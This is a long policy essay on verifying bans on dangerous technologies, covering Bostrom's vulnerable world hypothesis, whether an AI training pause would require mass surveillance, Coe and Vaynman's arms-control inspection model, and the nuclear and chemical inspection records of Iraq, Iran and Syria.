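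The map could also help an attacker. Nielsen writes that Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that a crude bomb could be made very simply from plutonium oxide powder, but refused to describe how. A physicist who read the interview then worked through the design. Knowing that a simple design existed was apparently a large part of the secret. Fortunately, nobody knows an easy way to make the powder.

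It is also hard to find out whether a black ball exists. Nielsen points out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, since it covers all possible future technologies and a decisive demonstration would be a catastrophe. He proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which black balls are extremely unlikely to appear even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He thinks many technologists assume this without arguing for it.

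Past safety supports the friendly view less than it may seem to. Suppose people have made 500 million inventions without drawing a black ball, and each carried the same small, independent risk, p. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)^500,000,000, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 6 in a billion. The record is therefore strong evidence against any higher risk. But at 6 in a billion, the next 500 million inventions would have a 95 percent chance of including a black ball. The record is also what one would expect if the risk were zero.

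Whether an invention is a black ball depends partly on what else people have invented. Nielsen notes that fire is much easier to deal with where there are fire-retardant materials and a fire service. Cheap vaccines and good masks might make an engineered pathogen survivable without any surveillance. Bostrom can accept this, because a technology that existing defences contain is by definition not a black ball. But that definition also makes the hypothesis harder to satisfy, since a black ball has to overcome every defence that people could deploy in time. Timing does favour the attacker, because an attack needs to succeed only once and a vaccine has to reach billions of people.

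The estimate that nothing would deter one person in a million is another weak point, because it is a guess. Many terrorists want something specific, so governments can bargain with them or threaten what they value. People who want destruction for its own sake are presumably fewer and may be worse at organising. Bostrom's examples, Al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and neither came close to devastating civilisation. This is reassuring about weapons that take an organisation to build, but less so about easy nukes, which anyone could build alone.

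Ćirković adds that the number of people who want to destroy the world is not fixed, and that surveillance could increase it. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. Heavy policing might similarly slide into totalitarianism, create more people who want to destroy the world, and so seem to justify heavier policing. He proposes reducing the apocalyptic residual by resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalising people, and presents this more as an addition to Bostrom's framework than as a criticism of it.

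A novel is poor evidence about how many people surveillance would radicalise, but arithmetic shows when the effect would matter. If surveillance doubled the number of plotters from 8,000 to 16,000 and stopped 99 percent of them, 160 would remain, far fewer than before. If it stopped only half, 8,000 would remain, and the world would have given up its privacy for nothing. The effect therefore matters most when surveillance misses many plotters, and judging by the record of existing surveillance, a real system probably would.

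Deradicalisation would also help less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from easily available weapons by only 5 or 10 percent. He reasons that nobody knows how many willing people a future weapon would require, which might be one, a thousand or a million. Halving the residual helps only if the required number lies between half the residual's present size and its full size, an interval that covers log₁₀2, or about 0.3, of an order of magnitude. If each order of magnitude is equally likely, the risk falls by 10 percentage points when the possible numbers span three orders of magnitude, and by 5 when they span six. Ćirković accepts that deradicalisation would not eliminate the danger and values it as a way to gain time.

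A government with the power to prevent a catastrophe may not use it for that, even if all the premises are true. Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make the danger of a first strike trivial to solve, by forbidding all states to use the weapon. But existing governments often leave easier problems unsolved or make them worse, for example by subsidising fuels that damage the climate. A world authority could serve a faction as easily as humanity. Bostrom also suggests that it might keep nuclear weapons of its own in case a state tried to rebuild an arsenal.

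One answer is to design surveillance that its operators cannot easily abuse. Bostrom mentions "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each decision-maker sees only the information the task requires. Nielsen proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provable" he means very strong safeguards, since no mathematical proof could cover the real world. He is hopeful partly because existing surveillance agencies face little outside oversight or competition, so designers have hardly tried the obvious improvements.

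He is also struck that Apple seems to do little harm, even though it knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the typical East German. This is limited evidence, because Apple cannot arrest anyone. The better comparison is function creep in government, as when US immigration officers searched driver's licence photographs.

### Would an AI ban end in a police state?

A ban on training the most powerful AI models does not yet require anything like freedom tags, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in large buildings. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) argued in 2023 that this would not last. Jeffrey Heninger's AI Impacts essay *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes him as saying that "we would need to create a worldwide police state" to keep an indefinite pause from failing in the long run.

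Matthew Barnett argues that a ban would require more surveillance over time, because improvements in chips and training methods keep making a model of any given ability cheaper to train. At first only a few companies can afford a forbidden training run, then any medium-sized firm, and eventually a person with an ordinary computer, which would make AI an "easy nuke" in Bostrom's terms. Research may also move to countries with weaker rules. Once individuals can train such models, inspecting large data centres is no longer enough. The authorities have to watch small computers everywhere and stop people from sharing better methods, which means policing what they say and publish.

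He did not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state, and he agreed that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. But in 2023 he thought the arguments for such a catastrophe were too abstract to justify that step. Nora Belrose, whom AI Impacts also quotes, worried that a global government powerful enough to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

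Heninger replies that the likely outcome is less dramatic than people have predicted. Ordinary laws, regulators and public opposition have held back several technologies for about 50 years, including nuclear power in the United States, while the rest of society carried on as before. He argues that this works because innovation depends on clusters of skilled people, investors and stable institutions, usually in one or a few cities. If regulation destroys a cluster, it typically does not re-form abroad, and countries that flout international rules rarely attract the best researchers. Countries can copy an existing technology much more easily than they can invent one, so regulators have a better chance of preventing an invention than of containing its spread.

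AI Impacts accepts that AI differs from the earlier cases. Researchers can work remotely, people can send a finished system anywhere as software, and simple economic models predict enormous gains for whoever adopts AI. But governments can regulate people by where they live, only a few companies can perform some steps in making advanced chips, and officials have no way to know whether promises of vast wealth from AI are more reliable than the usual hype.

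Part of the disagreement is about how fast training would get cheaper during a pause. Heninger expects progress in methods to slow dramatically as money and talent leave for other industries. If a forbidden run costs $1 billion today and a determined individual can spend $10,000, the price has to fall 100,000-fold before that person can afford it. That takes ten and a half years if the price falls threefold each year, but 83 years if the pause slows progress so much that the price halves only every five years. Heninger's expectation is reasonable for an industry whose progress depends on human researchers. It is less safe for AI, because if a regime lets people keep running existing models, those models may do the work of the researchers who left.

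Heninger and Matthew Barnett also have different lengths of time in mind. Heninger's cases lasted about 50 years, and he considers them useful evidence about a pause of 100 years but not much help with one of 1,000. According to AI Impacts, Barnett has argued that existing institutions might achieve a 50-year pause by gradually tightening rules, but that a 1,000-year pause would take something more dramatic. They therefore disagree much less about the next 50 years than the phrase "police state" suggests. A supporter who wants a pause of only a few decades for safety research does not have to decide how to maintain one for 1,000 years.

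They still disagree about the longer period. Heninger doubts that a police state would last better than ordinary regulation. In his view, an institution survives for 1,000 years by lasting one generation and then persuading the next that it is worth keeping, and a police state that not even the elite believes in will not maintain itself. But a ban on cheap AI may need more than a lasting institution, because an institution could keep its public support for centuries and still miss a person who trains a forbidden model at home.

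How much policing a pause needs also depends on how badly countries want to break it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that the temptation may be weaker than people assume. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if one country rushes to build superintelligent AI alone and 10 percent if neither side rushes. If a country's rival is holding back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to that risk. Winning may not be worth that, in which case the country has a reason to comply even if nobody forces it to. The reasoning fails for a government that expects its rival to cheat or does not believe in the danger.

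### Could a world government make tyranny permanent?

If enforcing a ban did require a world government, that government could outlast the danger that justified it. *The totalitarian threat*, by the economist Bryan Caplan (2008), considers whether a totalitarian world order could become stable. Caplan guesses at a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years (reproduced in Econlib 2008). He thinks people who turn to world government to handle global catastrophic risks could easily prepare the way for something worse.

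The history of totalitarian regimes is mildly reassuring. In a 2005 Econlib preview of the chapter, Caplan writes that the best thing one can say about the main ones is that they did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and its Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives.

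But all of these regimes had neighbours. East Germans could compare their lives with those in West Germany, and many tried to leave. Under a world government there would be nowhere to escape to and no rival to learn from. Bostrom acknowledges that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, the regime might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. Drawing on Caplan, The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argues that a global totalitarian regime could last longer and be more oppressive than any before it. Even so, its author puts the chance that such a regime would arise within a century or two of a world government's founding at far less than 50 percent.

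A permanent tyranny would be hard to establish from scratch. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, it would have to gain control of a large part of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. This is a good reason to think permanent tyranny is unlikely by default. The reason is weaker if there is already a world government with a surveillance system like the Panopticon, because whoever captured that government would already have much of the control they needed.

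Comparing the two dangers also depends on how long each would last. Bostrom counts as devastation some disasters from which humanity might recover within a few generations, whereas Caplan defines his tyranny as lasting a thousand years. Someone who believes that a black ball exists and that the Panopticon would stop it could still reasonably refuse to build the Panopticon if it made lasting tyranny even slightly more likely.

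Carlsmith sees a similar trade-off for AI. He wants governments to be able to restrain its development, but warns that many international schemes for doing so would concentrate power. He does not think a world government with a monopoly on force would clearly be desirable, even if it significantly reduced the danger from AI. He points to existing tools such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, and export controls. None of these requires cameras in people's homes, but they would work poorly against a forbidden model that someone could train at home.

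## Why better monitoring does not always produce agreements

Atomic energy inspectors can enter a country only with its government's permission, which governments often refuse. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Fear of cheating alone does not seem to explain why there are so few, since a state that fears cheating can ask to inspect the other side, which can agree if it intends to comply.

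*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that monitoring is often itself the obstacle to an agreement, because access that proves compliance also reveals secrets that a rival can exploit. The paper calls this the transparency-security trade-off.

### How the model works

The model has two states. A does the monitoring, and B may arm. They dispute something they can divide, such as territory, and bargain over it in every round. A can make B an offer or take a costly action that ends the game, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. If B accepts, it then decides in secret whether to spend money on arming.

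If B tries to arm and succeeds, everyone learns of it at once, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. If B fails, A may still detect the attempt, and is more likely to when B is open. The model has no false positives, meaning that A never detects an attempt B did not make. Coe and Vaynman say that a few false positives would not change the results, but that many would make deals harder to sustain, because A might punish a state that had complied.

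Without a deal, B arms, and A either puts up with it or takes its costly action. In a deal, A gives B better terms for as long as it sees no arming. When B relies on secrecy and A on its own spies and satellites, B will comply if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here k is the cost of an attempt to arm, λ is its chance of success, and τ is the chance that A detects it. S is the total value that the deal saves by avoiding arms and conflict, and G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under punishment. δ discounts the next round's payoffs. The left side is the reward B expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is its temptation to cheat. A higher τ raises the left side, so B complies once τ reaches a minimum level.

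If state A can see enough on its own to deter state B from violating the ban, the two can agree without inspections. Otherwise B has to open up to inspections, and what A learns may help it fight B. Above some level of openness, A would do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the openness needed to deter B is no greater than the openness that is safe for B.

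This example uses invented numbers and simplifies the model to one round with fixed payoffs. Suppose a deal gives each state 50. If B cheats, it gets 80 when A misses it and 30 when A catches it, so B no longer gains by cheating once A's chance of catching it reaches 60 percent. A would get 40 by attacking without inside knowledge. Inspections raise A's chance of catching B, but they also reveal secrets that make an attack more valuable. Detection can safely rise only until an attack would give A 50, as much as the deal.

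| Invented case | A's detection without inspections | Rise in the value of an attack per 10 points of extra detection | Highest safe detection | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few secrets near the weapons | 30% | 2 | 80% | Yes |
| Many secrets near the weapons | 30% | 5 | 50% | No |
| Many secrets, better satellites | 45% | 5 | 65% | Yes |
| Few secrets, but A learns more from each visit | 30% | 4 | 55% | No |

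In the full model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, state A would notice cheating immediately and respond as quickly as it would have without a deal. Signing would reduce neither side's security and would save both the expense of an arms race. On this account, fear of cheating prevents agreement only when the monitoring needed to remove that fear is itself dangerous.

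This depends on A responding when it catches B. Ikle's warning about governments that see a violation and do little applies here too. If B expects a weak response, it will need closer monitoring than the model implies.

### What the archives show

Coe and Vaynman look for the trade-off in three sets of negotiations. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States could not monitor Iraq's weapons programmes from outside the country. Inspectors therefore wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the same office guarded him, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest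 request would endanger the regime. Senior US officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons, but it no longer had any.

The recordings are good evidence that Saddam had reasons to fear inspectors even without weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. That is harder to establish, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and a US government determined to remove Saddam might have invaded anyway.

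Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Conscripts and civil aircraft were harder to limit because a government could quickly turn them to military use. Allied supervision of Germany after the First World War had shown that inspectors could monitor such forces, but Britain refused to have them at home. In 1932 the Admiralty warned the cabinet that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Ministers worried especially that inspectors would reveal the shortages to France, which relied on a British promise of protection against Germany, and this worry helped block an agreement.

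American and Soviet officials recognised the trade-off early in the Cold War. In the online appendix, Coe and Vaynman cite a 1951 CIA estimate that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but expose more American secrets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided that they could not accept such inspections either. SALT I, the arms treaty of 1972, set similar limits without inspectors. By then American satellites could observe missile launchers but not the missiles, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines. The balance of numbers had also changed, since a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind.

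The INF Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles of intermediate range. Their launchers could evade satellites by moving at night, so the treaty needed inspections. The United States first demanded access "anytime, anywhere", but gave up this demand after officials considered what Soviet inspectors could do with the same right. They nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal plant. The final treaty let each side monitor the gates of only one missile factory and carry out other limited inspections, all for a set period.

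Soviet leaders also changed their minds about how dangerous inspections were. In a 1986 debate about inspecting conventional forces, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were. The politicians outvoted him. They had come to think that inspections would embarrass the army without weakening the country.

The theory is hard to test because the evidence for how severe the trade-off was comes largely from officials' own statements, and a government that wants a treaty for other reasons may decide that its secrets matter less. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman offers one such reason. Unsettled politics in a rival country make its intentions less certain, which can make a closely monitored agreement worth the risk. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers were assessing Reagan's troubles at home, and in 1987 American officials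 were arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in the three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure does not show how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

### When better sensors help

Monitoring technology improves in two rows of the invented table. Better satellites made a deal possible because A needed less from inspections, but learning more from each inspection made a deal impossible because each visit became more dangerous to B. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) explains what determines which outcome occurs.

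One condition is that a state can use the monitoring technology without the other's consent. Small satellites easily meet it. Rivals already use them for spying, so using the same images to check a treaty exposes nothing new. Commercial images also let a government prove an accusation in public without revealing its secret methods.

When monitoring needs consent, the inspected state wants to be able to limit what the other side collects and confirm that the limit holds, which Vaynman calls demonstrable control. A mounted camera offers much of this control because both sides can agree on its resolution and field of view. A human inspector offers less because nobody can stop the inspector from turning around or check what the inspector remembers. A drone offers even less because it can change course.

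Technology that helps a state hide violations also makes agreements harder to reach, while technology that helps it protect secrets unrelated to the treaty makes them easier. Most methods of concealment do both. A state can also hide things better if it knows details of the sensors. In 1979, American officials feared that the Soviet Union had learned details of US reconnaissance satellites, and members of Congress questioned whether satellites could still verify the SALT II treaty.

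Vaynman expects AI to make agreements less likely overall. It helps where satellite monitoring is enough, because software can search far more images than analysts can. But it makes inspections harder to agree on, because a government cannot tell what a rival might learn by using software to analyze a harmless-looking measurement, and the rival will not share its algorithms to provide reassurance.

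This is a reasoned forecast, since no treaty explicitly used AI for monitoring when she wrote. She based it partly on the weaknesses of image-recognition systems at the time, which could be fooled by small changes to a picture. Her point about inference has become stronger because language models can now combine documents and records that analysts once had to read one by one.

### Which technologies are hardest to limit

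The technology being controlled also affects how much access inspectors need and how much they learn. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley draws on, describe a technology with two variables. Distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, determines how much monitoring a treaty needs. Integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might see.

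| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles after 1970: treaties that satellites could check | Warships: treaties that relied on national intelligence |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: treaty with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons and drones: no agreed limits |

An enrichment plant can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check which it is making. They learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft, which helped governments accept inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During the 1970s, it became difficult to tell whether a spacecraft was a weapon, and to inspect it without exposing other secrets. A craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces and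 businesses increasingly depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the US Space Shuttle in a ban, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the inspections needed to verify a comprehensive ban could reveal too much.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases. Five had the worst combination for arms control, and only one of these, biotechnology, produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The pattern fits the theory, but only two cases had the best combination, and several of the others were neutral. Vaynman and Volpe also explain SALT I differently. In the early 1960s, military missiles and space rockets used similar launch pads, but by the 1970s the missiles were in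 hardened silos, which made the two easier to tell apart. Satellites improved in the same period, so it is impossible to tell from one treaty which change mattered more.

They forecast that controls on military AI will fail because it belongs with the worst cases. This goes beyond their evidence, since they deliberately left out technologies that only form part of weapons or improve them, such as microprocessors. The prospects for control also depend on which part of AI a treaty covers. Daley places large training clusters between missile silos and biotechnology because the buildings are easy to see but the same chips may serve both a chatbot company and an intelligence agency.

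### Three inspections or seven

Even when both governments accept some inspections, they cannot use an instrument to determine how many are enough. In the test-ban talks of 1963, the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. The American number had already changed several times. TIME's *world test ban chronology* puts it at 20 in 1960. US policy was still ten in early February 1963, when William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, told the CIA director that six would be enough, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the File*. Better seismology explains some of the fall but did not determine the number.

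Foster expected 40 or 50 unexplained tremors a year in the Soviet Union, and thought intelligence might rule out up to half. Suppose that 25 remained, that inspectors chose among them at random, and that they always recognised a test site when they reached it.

| Secret tests among the 25 events | Chance of catching at least one with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 28% |
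| 5 | 50% | 84% |

Seven inspections are clearly better, but a single test would probably go undetected either way. Foster's staff thought that the Soviet Union could get away with one test or a few small ones, but not with a series large enough to matter. To decide whether that was good enough, politicians had to judge how much a few secret tests would help the Soviet Union and how much risk Washington would accept.

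Opponents of a ban could also use technical doubts selectively. They stressed the conditions in which exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity would best muffle the tremor. According to Daley, supporters replied that this was hard to do and that a country caught doing it would face serious consequences. Both sides made technical claims, but the science did not determine how much proof either should require.

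The two governments also disagreed about what they had already offered. In December 1962, Khrushchev accepted two or three inspections, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had proposed two to four. He regarded more than three as spying. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, in conversations without an interpreter.

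Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, tried to get around Khrushchev's limit of three inspections a year. In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, he pointed out that almost three quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kuril Islands and Kamchatka, where there was little for a spy to see. He suggested 15 inspections over five years for the whole country and another 10 for the Kurils alone. This would keep Khrushchev's average of three a year for the country as a whole, while allowing the United States to carry out up to seven in a single year. In the model's terms, the proposal added detection where it reduced Soviet security the least.

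It is unclear whether any formula would have worked. Wiesner did not know whether the Soviet Union wanted a ban at all, and on 15 July Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three inspections, as the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records.

### Could an AI agreement escape the same loop?

Daley argues that these problems would worsen one another in an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. Its rival then becomes less sure that it is complying, and opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and revives the fear of spying. AI speeds up this cycle because software that detects a forbidden run might also infer a laboratory's schedule from its chip use, power consumption and hiring. Governments must also consider what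 future software could extract from the records they hand over today.

Daley argues this but does not measure it. The loop can also run backwards. During the INF talks, American officials wanted less access once they realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access in the United States. Reciprocal inspections might restrain AI hawks similarly, since anyone who wants to examine a Chinese data centre would have to let Chinese inspectors into an American one.

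Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party inspector that reports only whether a state is complying. Daley's version is a technical secretariat run by both governments, with a "filterability" requirement that the inspected side be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. This could weaken the link between access and spying. But the UN teams in Iraq were also third parties, and the CIA infiltrated them. A secretariat that mostly receives narrow automated reports would give spies fewer openings than teams inspecting buildings in person. But it would do less to satisfy domestic opponents, who would have to trust the inspector's verdict without seeing the evidence.

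Unilateral sensing reduces the need for access. Satellites can photograph a large data centre without anyone's permission, though they can't show what its chips are computing. Negotiators could copy SALT I and limit features that satellites can see, such as the number and size of data centres, instead of the size of training runs. A cap on data centres would be easier to check, but it would also stop a great deal of lawful computing. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could similarly have prevented mechanised armies by banning all motor vehicles, but civilians would have lost them too.

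Daley also wants scientists from both countries to test monitoring methods before their governments commit to positions. An international group did this for nuclear tests, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later used its work, but the work took two decades. Daley thinks there will be less time for AI.

Better monitoring does not help if one side does not want an agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, arming produces nothing of value in itself, so avoiding it always leaves something for the two states to share. AI development differs because it also produces goods that people pay for. Daley concedes that a country expecting a decisive and lasting advantage from its lead would have no reason to join an agreement. Such a country might refuse inspections even if the inspector could learn only whether it was complying.

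## The record of earlier technology bans

Governments have banned several technologies, and the monitoring varies widely. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical sites. No international body inspects for biological weapons. Police enforce drug laws. Hospitals and other scientists are the main check on anyone who wants to edit the genes of future children.

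| Banned activity | What monitors could watch | Who watched | What they missed | What followed detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building nuclear weapons | Uranium, plutonium, large plants | IAEA, intelligence agencies | Iraq's secret enrichment before 1991 | Sanctions, air strikes or long delays |
| Having chemical weapons | Declared stocks, chemical plants | OPCW, intelligence agencies | Part of Syria's stock | Missile strikes, loss of voting rights |
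| Having biological weapons | Very little from outside | Intelligence agencies | Most of the Soviet programme | Private diplomatic pressure |
| Selling drugs for non-medical use | Fields, shipments, dealers | Police and customs | Enough to supply hundreds of millions of people | Prison, after which other sellers step in |
| Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Clinics, trial registers | Hospitals, ethics committees, colleagues | He Jiankui's experiment | Prison |

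### Nuclear safeguards and Iraq's second programme

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear weapons to all its members except the five that had tested one by 1967. The members barred from having them declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks the declarations. Its inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with each plant's records. The system has a detection threshold, which is the smallest violation it can reliably detect. The agency designs its checks around the loss of either 8 kilograms of plutonium or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Each is roughly what a country needs for a first bomb.

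These checks can show that declared material is still in place, but Iraq also had undeclared material. According to Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year before the Gulf War, but the areas Iraq had declared covered little more than a quarter of the site. Newspapers had speculated for years about the rest. In April 1991 the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare everything and let inspectors look for it.

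The first team found most of the declared uranium within days, with Iraqi help, but no proof of a secret programme. At Tuwaitha, someone had wrecked buildings further after the bombing and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide evidence. At Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed an electricity supply far larger than such a factory would need.

Reconnaissance photographs from intelligence agencies showed Iraqis digging up large discs as soon as the first team of inspectors had left. Experts who had worked on the American atomic bomb in the 1940s studied photographs of Tarmiya, and the discs turned out to be magnets for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with electromagnets. For three days, guards kept the second team out of the camp where the discs were held, and by then the equipment had gone. The inspectors traced it to another camp and arrived unannounced.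 Two of them climbed a water tower, saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit, and sent colleagues to chase it. Those colleagues photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment.

In July, with a Security Council deadline approaching, Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. It still withheld some information. According to FAS, an American scientists' organisation, it released considerably more about its centrifuges and bomb design after Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel left Iraq in August 1995.

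Even the material Iraq had declared was less secure than it seemed. In late summer 1990 Iraq began a crash programme to extract bomb-grade uranium from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards, and by January 1991 it was ready to start, according to FAS. The used fuel held more than 35 kilograms of uranium-235, though in a form hard to extract quickly. Inspectors visited every six months, so Iraq might have had months to work before they noticed the fuel was missing.

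The inspectors of 1991 did well, but under conditions that few other inspectors will have. Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions, and the Security Council had authorised the inspectors to go almost anywhere. They also had to follow up false leads. According to a United Nations report, the tenth team searched a site for an underground plutonium reactor and found no underground facility. The fear behind the 2003 invasion was a false positive with much worse consequences. Investigators afterwards found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation.

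### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA responded to Iraq with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement that states can choose to sign. It requires them to report more, including research and equipment manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, often at a day's notice or less, and wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium. With these powers, they could have entered the other three quarters of Tuwaitha, but they would still have needed a reason to suspect Tarmiya in order to find it.

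For states with the protocol, the IAEA can try to reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use, including any the state might have hidden. In 2024, 137 states had both full safeguards and the protocol, and the IAEA reached this conclusion for 75 of them. In June 2026 the European Union again put the number at 75, with 63 more under evaluation. The agency can therefore rule out hidden material in only slightly more than half of the states that accept the strictest checks. An evaluation can take years, so the lack of a conclusion does not make a state a suspect.

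The IAEA's board has formally found six states in breach of their safeguards agreements, but routine inspection exposed few of the breaches. Iraq's came to light after a war. New leaders in Romania revealed what the previous regime had done, and Libya gave up its programme after secret talks with Britain and the United States. An Iranian exile group publicised the enrichment plant at Natanz, and Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria before the agency had heard of it. The North Korean case was the only one that began with the inspectors' own measurements. In 1992, their samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, but it still tested a bomb in 2006.

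### Iran in 2026

Iran shows how quickly a country can go from being one of the most closely inspected in the world to one of the least. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and IAEA inspectors also lost access to its centrifuge workshops that month. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach over undeclared material and activities. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety.

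The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when the attacks began. At 60 percent, that much uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount the agency's checks aim to protect, though Iran would have to enrich it further for a typical weapon. The agency does not know where the uranium is now. It also does not know the exact location of one of Iran's four declared enrichment plants, because it cancelled its first visit there when the attacks began.

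Satellites have provided only a partial substitute. The agency saw in commercial images that vehicles were regularly coming and going at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but it could not see what the vehicles were carrying. When the agency asked to go in, Iran replied that the site had suffered an illegal attack.

Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the June 2025 strikes on Iran destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running. But the strikes also ended most of the monitoring. As of November 2026, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. Iran says that safe access to the bombed sites is impossible. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that there is no technical obstacle. Iran has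 also kept inspectors out of sites that were not bombed, so damage cannot fully explain the lack of access.

Diplomatic enforcement took much longer than the bombing. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four Western powers acknowledge that the IAEA's statute required the board to report its finding to the Security Council, and that the board delayed this for more than a year to give Iran time to change course. On 9 September 2026, the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran. Russia and China voted against and can veto any Council action, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls a response unlikely. When the board reported Iran in 2006, the Council imposed a series of sanctions. The inspectors did their job both times, but what the great powers wanted had changed.

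Nine states have nuclear weapons, with 12,187 warheads between them at the start of 2026, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees 'concerning' rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. AI Impacts points out that many more countries could have built them, but calls the evidence on whether the nuclear ban has worked mixed. Inspections probably helped. But Germany, Japan and South Korea also have American promises of protection, which weaken their reasons for wanting a bomb, and we can't separate the effect of inspections from the effect of those promises.

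### Chemical weapons and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans an entire class of weapons for all its members. Members had to declare their stocks and destroy them while OPCW inspectors watched. They declared about 72,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. Inspectors also visit civilian factories that make or use chemicals suitable for weapons. This is probably the largest disarmament effort that outsiders have verified, although they could confirm the destruction only of stocks that governments declared.

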